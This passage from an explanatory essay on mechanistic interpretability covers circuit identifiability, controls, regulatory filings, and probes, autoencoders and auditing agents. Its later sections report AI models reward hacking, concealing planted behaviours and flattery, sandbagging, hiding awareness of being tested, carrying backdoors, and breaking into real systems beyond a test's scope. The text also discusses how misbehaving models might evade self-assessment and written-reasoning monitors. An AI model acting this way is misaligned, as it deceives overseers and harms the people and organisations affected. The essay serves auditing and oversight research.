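Another response is to require that the explanation generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a very contrived map gives some control over the network, but deny that it explains much. They imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. An explanation of a network should likewise predict the network's behaviour on inputs that the analyst did not use to find the map.

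Sutter and colleagues' results support this requirement. Their non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the test sentences contained only names absent from the maps' training data. A random held-out sample of sentences would not have exposed this failure, so the analyst has to choose test inputs that differ from the training data in a way that should not affect the proposed algorithm.

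### Controls

Any of these scores can mislead unless the analyst also runs the same test where it ought to fail. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random versions, the probability of that result by luck alone is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5%. Less demanding controls randomise only one block or rotate the activations at the layer under study, and neither requires retraining. Each control rules out a different explanation. For example, randomising one block can test whether a result depends on what that block learned.

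Sparse autoencoders need this kind of control as much as alignment maps do. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote descriptions of the features, then used them to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When they also gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, the score dropped to about chance, so the random networks' features did reflect real properties of the text.

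Features from random networks were mostly simple and tended to respond to one word or a few, at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. A good average description score is not enough to show that a model learned to compute the features, though the study does not show that features from trained models are meaningless.

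The natural control for a circuit is a random set of the same number of components from the same layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the five selected heads cut performance on the school mathematics problems by about 40%, while disabling five random heads cut it by about 6%. In the study of grammar, replacing the most selective 1% of units with an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. Without the random group, a reader could attribute the whole drop to the selected units.

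The same control works when the analyst keeps a circuit and disables the rest of the model. Keeping only a 79-head version of the circuit for in-context learning left the margin on prompts with rare labels 0.47 short of the intact model's 1.14. Keeping a random set of about the same size left it 0.98 short, no better than keeping no heads at all. The circuit contains much of the mechanism, but clearly not all of it.

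Researchers can also test a method on a network whose algorithm they already know. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains networks to give the outputs that a chosen algorithm predicts under interchange interventions, and other researchers convert short programs directly into weights. A method that fails to recover the known algorithm is unlikely to do better on an unknown one. Success is weaker evidence because networks built this way may be tidier than ordinary ones. Benchmarks such as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) let researchers compare methods on the same models and tasks. MIB scores methods for finding circuits separately from methods for finding an algorithm's variables.

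The last control is to test the circuit on new inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used a quick gradient-based method to find circuits for the name task with 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on sentences with extra filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, so the first circuit was poor even on the sentences it was found on. An analyst should report the scores on both the original and the new inputs, because a low score on new inputs can mean either that the circuit is too specialised or that it never worked.

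### What an analyst should report

An analyst who offers a decomposition as evidence should report at least the following. Méloux and colleagues ask for most of it.

- The behaviour, the prompts and the kinds of component considered.
- The value that replaced each disabled part, and whether the test removed whole components or single connections.
- Faithfulness, completeness and minimality, with an account of how the analyst searched for parts that the circuit had left out.
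- For a claimed algorithm, the IIA, the way the analyst chose base and source inputs, and the kind of alignment map allowed.
- The same scores for untrained networks and for random circuits of the same size.
- Results on inputs that differ from the original ones in a way that should not matter.
- How much the results vary between samples and repeated runs, and any rival explanation that scored as well.

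Méloux and colleagues don't require these tests for exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. An auditor therefore needs to run them only before presenting a hypothesis as a finding.

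## Checking whether other analysts would find the same parts

Two analysts can report different parts of the same network even when both sets of parts pass all of these tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria. The two overseers of the bank's loan model named different parts because they had different purposes. Identifiability concerns analysts who should agree because they share a purpose and a standard of evidence.

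### How two explanations can pass every test

Suppose a network adds x, y and z using three internal states. They hold x + y, y + z and y, and the network adds the first two and subtracts the third:

(x + y) + (y + z) − y = x + y + z

One analyst claims that the network adds x and y, then adds z. Another claims that it adds y and z, then adds x. Both test their claims with interchange interventions on the base input (1, 2, 3).

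| State copied from the source run | Claim's prediction | Result with source (4, 5, 6) | Result with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | New x + y, plus old z | 9 + 5 − 2 = 12 | 11 + 5 − 2 = 14 |
| y + z | Old x, plus new y + z | 3 + 11 − 2 = 12 | 3 + 16 − 2 = 17 |

Each claim predicts its results correctly for any inputs. Testing the rest of the network doesn't help, because the first analyst can treat the states for y + z and y as a joint representation of z, since their difference is z, and the second can treat the states for x + y and y as a joint representation of x. A regulator who asked which two inputs the network combines first would get two answers, both with perfect scores. A description that named all three states would be better than either, but neither analyst's results give a reason to look for it.

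### Counting explanations in small networks

To find out how common this is, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose value followed from the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total. A neuron can have several readings because its activation can take more than two values. If it is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are, an analyst can read it as "or" by counting 1 and 2 as true, or as "and" by counting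 only 2 as true.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that such a network could implement. They found 159 ways to match these formulas to groups of neurons with perfect IIA, some for each formula, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced these numbers, so a network with less spare capacity may allow fewer explanations. But the last few layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits. More than one explanation remained even when the simplest was preferred.

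### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can make a search avoid the circuits it has already found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the name task in GPT-2 and found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each produced the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Avoiding earlier circuits was not the main cause of this low overlap, because 20 ordinary runs with different random starting values shared just 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in any of them.

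Chen and colleagues' results do not quite establish their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in normal use. Their search adjusts which of about 32,500 edges to keep until the remaining network does the task, so it may assemble a circuit that the full model does not use. The search Drori tested did this for a meaningless task. Also, removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy drops to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the few shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

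Some evidence suggests that the shared edges are important. In the 20 runs that avoided earlier circuits, 11 edges appeared every time, and these 11 alone gave more than 90% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using three of the 11, it found no good circuit for the task as a whole, but it still found good circuits when all the prompts gave the names in the same order.

A model may use several different circuits for what looks like one task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that differently worded prompts about subject–verb agreement fell into two groups in GPT-2 small, and the groups' circuits barely overlapped. The usual procedure would miss this split. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* points out that it averages scores over all the examples and returns one circuit, without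 checking whether the model processes the examples in the same way.

### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether other neurons could produce it.

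Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step ("Simba"). This made the model prefer the first-step answer for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

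Changing the answer rarely required the full group of neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did so |
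|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

The model's confidence probably explains part of this. If the right answer leads by 2 and each of 12 neurons can reduce the lead by 0.5, any five will change the answer, and many pairs of such groups have no neurons in common. If the lead is 5, changing the answer takes 11 neurons, and any two groups of 11 share at least ten. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the result needs confirming.

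Finding a subset that can push a model to another answer doesn't show which parts compute the original one. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the same 12 neurons their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, so they were supplying a nearly constant signal, with no sign of information about the particular city. Yavuz therefore recommends swapping in values from other questions as a second control, and wants researchers to report the model's original lead and the sizes of the subsets that work.

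### Different circuits that may do the same thing

If different circuits do the same computation, the lack of a unique circuit matters less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this in five Pythia models with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to give the word that came next the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Three samples for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

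In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by about 38% on average, and two from different bands by about 37%. Overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The edges found for only one band were not specialised for it, since adding them to the edges common to all conditions improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model.

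The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the main result more convincing, although the copying circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with more common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with more common words.

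### When analysts choose different settings

Those circuits all came from the same search method, but two analysts may well choose different methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared two methods for scoring components and found that their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. The circuits that one of the methods gave for two different tasks overlapped more, by 0.56.

This matters for companies that must explain their systems to a regulator. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures needed to help people interpret its outputs. It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. A company could offer a circuit as evidence, though these passages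 do not require one. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product-safety law.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such a filing would depend on the analyst. The study used GPT-2 small and the name task, and varied seven choices:

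- the method for scoring edges
- the value that replaces a disabled edge
- the kind of altered prompt
- the metric
- the threshold that sets the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from published work. One of the seven scoring methods failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file, identifying the part of the model most involved and how widely the circuit spread.

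The flip rate is the chance that two different settings lead to different statements. If N settings give n₁ copies of one statement, n₂ of another, and so on, then

F = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] ÷ [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten settings produce three different statements, with counts of 5, 3 and 2. The sum in brackets is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. Two analysts who picked different settings at random would disagree about 69% of the time.

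Mahale's settings produced nine different statements, with a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, at 41.1%, was that the behaviour came from a widely spread circuit in the early layers, and the next, at 28.5%, was that it came from a small circuit in the late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less.

| What the analysts standardise | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
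| The metric, which had more influence than any other setting | 59.4% |
| The statement, by leaving out circuit size | 57.3% |
| The statement in the same way, comparing only circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

Size explains much of the disagreement, but when size was held fixed and left out of the statement, more than a quarter of pairs still differed on which part of the model was responsible. Random circuits of equal size differed in 38.2% of pairs, so the real circuits carried some information.

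Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a statement only if

share of settings that give the commonest statement ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. With α at 20%, at least 80% of settings must agree. The example with counts of 5, 3 and 2 reaches only 50%, and Mahale's own result 41.1%. Passing still allows considerable disagreement. If 80 of 100 settings give one statement and 20 give another, about 32% of pairs differ.

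Under this criterion, a regulator does not have to decide which setting is right. But somebody has to decide which settings are reasonable, and a company could pad the list with settings that give the same result. The company could also file only very large circuits. In Mahale's data, all circuits with 5,000 or more edges gave the same statement as others of their size, but so did random ones. A regulator should therefore also ask how often random circuits agree.

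The study covers one model and one task, and the settings that passed its threshold are spread unevenly across metrics. The threshold rejected 78% of settings that used one metric and 0.3% of those that used another, so a single metric accounts for 52% of the results. Another reasonable set of choices could give a figure other than 73.2%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mahale also disputes the idea that different circuits do the same thing. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.015. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

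κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two circuits are each right on 90% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still both be right or both be wrong on 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but their kappa will be 0.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports agreement of 78–93% for all but the smallest model, but this is little evidence of a shared mechanism. Its circuits in those models were right about 88–96% of the time, so unrelated mistakes would produce agreement of roughly 79–92%. Most of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the transfer tests. A kappa near zero is not strong evidence of different mechanisms either, because two incomplete copies of one mechanism could fail on different prompts.

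The quality of the circuits better explains the disagreement. The copying study used one main search method and chose its thresholds partly for faithfulness. About a third of Mahale's statements came from circuits with only 10 edges, and the least accurate circuits picked the right one of two names about 51% of the time. Circuits that close to chance cannot share a mechanism for the task. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%, so poor circuits cannot explain all of the disagreement. The name task may also have several routes to the answer, as the results on word order suggest, while the copying task was designed to have one.

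Researchers could settle the question by taking only accurate circuits from many settings and testing each on the conditions that produced the others. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the name experiment on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study. The evidence so far supports the claim that one careful procedure can find interchangeable circuits, but not that analysts who choose their own procedures will find them.

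### What an analyst can do

A regulator could prescribe the prompts, method and settings. This suits filings and comparisons between versions of a model, where any change in the result should come from the model. The rules would have to cover almost every choice an analyst makes, since fixing the metric alone still left a flip rate of 59.4%. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes developing such protocols through continuous public review of experiments, including failed replications. Better methods would also help. A common way to score an edge multiplies the total change in its activation by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Between samples of prompts, their circuits varied less than those from the common method in some cases and no more in others. However,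 a prescribed method makes analysts agree whether or not it finds the right parts, so the regulator should first test it on networks with known algorithms.

Incident investigators and editors do better with a family of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) recommends repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the result varies. In the copying study, keeping the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. An investigator can base an explanation on those edges, but an editor also has to check the rarer ones, which could act as backups. If the model uses different circuits for differently worded prompts, each wording needs its own family.

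When giving a general explanation to the public or to someone affected by a decision, the analyst can make a coarser claim. "The model discards the repeated name" can stay true even if the heads responsible change. But coarser claims are not always more stable. Mahale's simplest statement for affected people had only two versions, and 39.5% of pairs still differed. Coarser claims can also be uninformative. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a task's typical circuit covered a median of 89% of the attention heads and MLP blocks important for a single prompt, compared with 4% when the units were neurons. But with the same scoring method, disabling a task's own heads and blocks did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than disabling those of another task.

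The remaining option is to accept several explanations, as long as each one lets analysts predict and control the behaviour. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues) cites as theories that make the same predictions from different basic quantities. Accepting several explanations suits monitoring and early auditing, which need little agreement between analysts. It is a poor basis for a regulatory filing when the explanations contradict each other on the point at issue. A company that can attribute the behaviour to either early or late layers should have to report both explanations.

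## What decompositions have contributed to audits and monitoring

A decomposition can be useful for monitoring or early auditing even if another analyst would have divided the network differently. But an overseer can use methods that don't divide the network. A person or another AI system can read what the model writes, including its reasoning. A linear probe, a very simple classifier, can test for one pattern in the activations, and a second language model can learn to describe the activations in words. Most decompositions take more work than these methods, so they are worth using only if they find, explain or fix something the other methods miss.

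### Detecting danger while a model runs

A linear probe gives an activation vector x the score

w · x + b

and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The vector w and the number b come from labelled examples. One simple way to get w is to take the average activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), w is (2, 0), and the probe ignores the second number. This direction counts as a feature, since it stands for one concept, but the rest of the activations remain undivided.

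Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would do better on unfamiliar prompts, because their features might match concepts the model uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which were also much simpler and needed little compute. This was one of the results that led the team to turn to more practical work.

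*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also from 2025, tested whether adding autoencoders to simpler methods helps on tasks where detecting a concept is difficult. Autoencoders did better on some individual datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement. A 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests one reason. On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A monitor can't use a feature that the autoencoder missed. These percentages may not carry over to real activations, whose features may be easier or harder to recover.

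Neurons have done somewhat better as detectors, at least when there are no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons using each neuron's most activating passages, written description and J-lens readout. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could therefore be used to detect a new danger until someone has collected enough examples to train a probe.

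Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports the most promising recent results for probes. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire's researchers found a direction for it by comparing average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that cheated at turning aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the image.

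Probes based on this kind of signal caught reward hacking that monitors reading the model's written reasoning had missed, and they worked well beyond their training data. Goodfire also found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three sets of tasks. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a memorised solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so a narrower definition would give a lower figure. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

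An overseer can also ask the model itself to flag misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can also be wrong. If dangerous conversations are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate makes most flags false, so reviewers need the priority scores.

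Since June 2026, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. It is a strong alternative to any decomposition for catching harmful requests from users. It is less suitable when the model itself may be misbehaving, because a model that conceals its misconduct could also conceal it in the assessment. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either, since Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Probes are most valuable in these cases, and they need only one direction.

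### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test auditing methods fairly by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. In Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025, four teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. Three of the four found the objective. Semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, was also a good baseline in that game, so the teams' success is not clear evidence that they needed autoencoder features.

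People can't play such a game again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to examine. The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a method called KTO, which also penalised examples of confession.

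The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

Three of the tools changed how the agent prompted the target. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, another language model wrote varied prompts for the agent.

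| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or changed activations performed worse than the assisted prompting tools. They helped most with models trained on documents and only on examples of good concealment, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

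The average includes cases where the tools helped and others where they failed completely. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. None of the activation tools helped the agent discover this favouritism. With assisted user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The autoencoder tool read activations from 50 general questions, which probably did little to activate whatever produced the favouritism.

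In other cases, a tool revealed the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

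The benchmark shows how much the features helped this agent, which matters for planning automated audits. It doesn't establish how much information the features contain, because a more capable agent might make better use of them. Prompting also has limits. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which access to the model's outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

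Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning (further training on one kind of material) changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a behaviour that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. On the hardest models in the benchmark, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

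### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the activation-reading tool that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone:

activation → description → rebuilt activation

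Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt vector match the original. A description that omits important information makes the original vector harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but in tests on three Claude models they became more informative as training continued.

During the audit, the tool showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. This finding concerns what the model represented at one moment and doesn't require a list of the neurons or features involved. On an automated auditing test, agents with the tool outperformed agents using the comparison methods and could succeed without access to the misaligned model's training data.

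*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that an analyst can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts the target model never had. These weaknesses matter less in an audit, where someone can check each lead, as Anthropic did by using other interpretability techniques and changing the prompts. In a monitor that reads millions of conversations, every invented thought could cause a false alarm.

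The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used even simpler methods. Its most informative experiment suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the audit as a case where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* predicts that neither internal nor behavioural methods will justify great confidence on their own, and recommends using them together. Both of Anthropic's audits fit this advice, since in each the internal evidence led to a claim that the researchers could test in another way.

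### What fine-tuning and unlearning change

A decomposition has a clearer advantage when an auditor wants to know what a round of training changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which is easy because both models have the same list of neurons. They studied models with planted backdoors (behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on), models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. They found neurons behind the trained behaviours and built methods that detect the behaviours from the weights. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had, so descriptions of the original neurons remain useful to an auditor.

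The comparison requires the original model. People who download a modified model often know which model it came from, but not everything that someone changed. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction that makes them refuse requests. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues considered what would happen if that person had also added a backdoor.

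In a small, informal study of 16 models with backdoors, steering along a direction taken from an earlier Anthropic probe for hidden misbehaviour was no better at switching off the backdoors than steering along random directions. A direction based on the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The results suggest that a direction good enough for detecting misbehaviour may be useless for controlling it. This problem doesn't affect every direction, since Shone and Dunlap found that the output vectors of well-chosen neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do.

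Shone and Dunlap also examined unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. They used published models that had been through unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models answer fewer of the questions correctly, but most of the methods they tested seem to stop the model from using the knowledge rather than remove it. Where the forgetting extended to new material, it appeared to work like a backdoor triggered by the forbidden subject.

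A company that certified such a model from its test scores would make a false claim about what the model knows. A relearning test like Shilov and colleagues' can show that knowledge survived by testing the model as a whole, without analyzing its neurons. Analyzing neurons can help explain what stops the model from using that knowledge. Someone building a better editing method needs that explanation, but a regulator may need only the relearning test.

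### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a government ministry wants to use a language model to summarise proposed laws and asks an auditor whether the model slants its answers on any subject. The model is one from AuditBench that expresses scepticism about regulating AI when it discusses specific legislation. Its developers trained it on documents to instil this behaviour and also trained it not to admit it.

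The auditor chooses autoencoder features as the unit because they can suggest subjects nobody thought to ask about. Following Sheshadri and colleagues' procedure, the auditor runs 50 general questions through the model and lists the 50 most active layer-50 features at each token. A language model discards positions where the features have no common theme. The features at the remaining positions include some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government.

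These features are only a lead, since a model can represent criticism of government without agreeing with it. So the auditor asks the model for its views on particular AI bills, asks matching questions about medicines and food safety, and repeats all the questions with the original Llama model as a control. In the benchmark, the agent followed the same lead by asking about AI policy until the model showed a bias against regulating AI specifically. If the original Llama shows no such bias, the auditor can advise the ministry not to use the model for laws about AI. Another auditor can check this advice without an autoencoder, because the final evidence is the model's answers.

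The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with features, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. At those rates, it would take 11 runs with chat alone to match the chance of success of one run with features. Even after a successful run, the auditor has up to ten guesses to check.

But other tools would have been better for the search. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, another kind of language model that describes activations, and in 15 of 16 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. All of these rates may be somewhat inflated, because this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing the tools. The auditor could reasonably have started with assisted prefilling or text completion and turned to features only if those found nothing.

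If the ministry then wanted to repair the model, features would again be a poor choice. Suppressing everything related to AI regulation would damage the summaries without necessarily removing the bias. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviour with LoRA, which made a small addition to the weights. That addition is the natural unit for a repair, and the model's developers could subtract it. An auditor who had only the finished model and the original Llama could compare the two models' neurons instead.

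### Investigations of real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It found the fourth in a set that this search had missed, then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A scan flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

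This work depended on finding the right transcripts, and a catalogue of neurons would not have replaced that search. Anthropic's explanation in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes the whole agent and its surroundings. Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It applies the same explanation to a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

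Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in these investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of its situation influenced it. A transcript may not settle either question. If a model writes that a target must be simulated and then attacks it, the model may have made an honest mistake, or it may have recognised that the target was real and rationalised attacking it anyway. A probe or a written description of the model's activations just before the attack could help an investigator distinguish the two, using a feature to test a claim about an agent.

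Finding the cause of a decision can require a more detailed decomposition. In a small example from *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. Adding a statement that the user planned to do harm with the answer reduced its accuracy to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

The researchers traced the fall in accuracy to features for detecting harm and for refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the right answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. A probe could have shown that the model detected the threat, but not how this changed the answer. The result is preliminary, and the task was very simple. Someone editing the model might also want to leave the refusal feature alone, since it may help the model refuse requests that really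 are dangerous.
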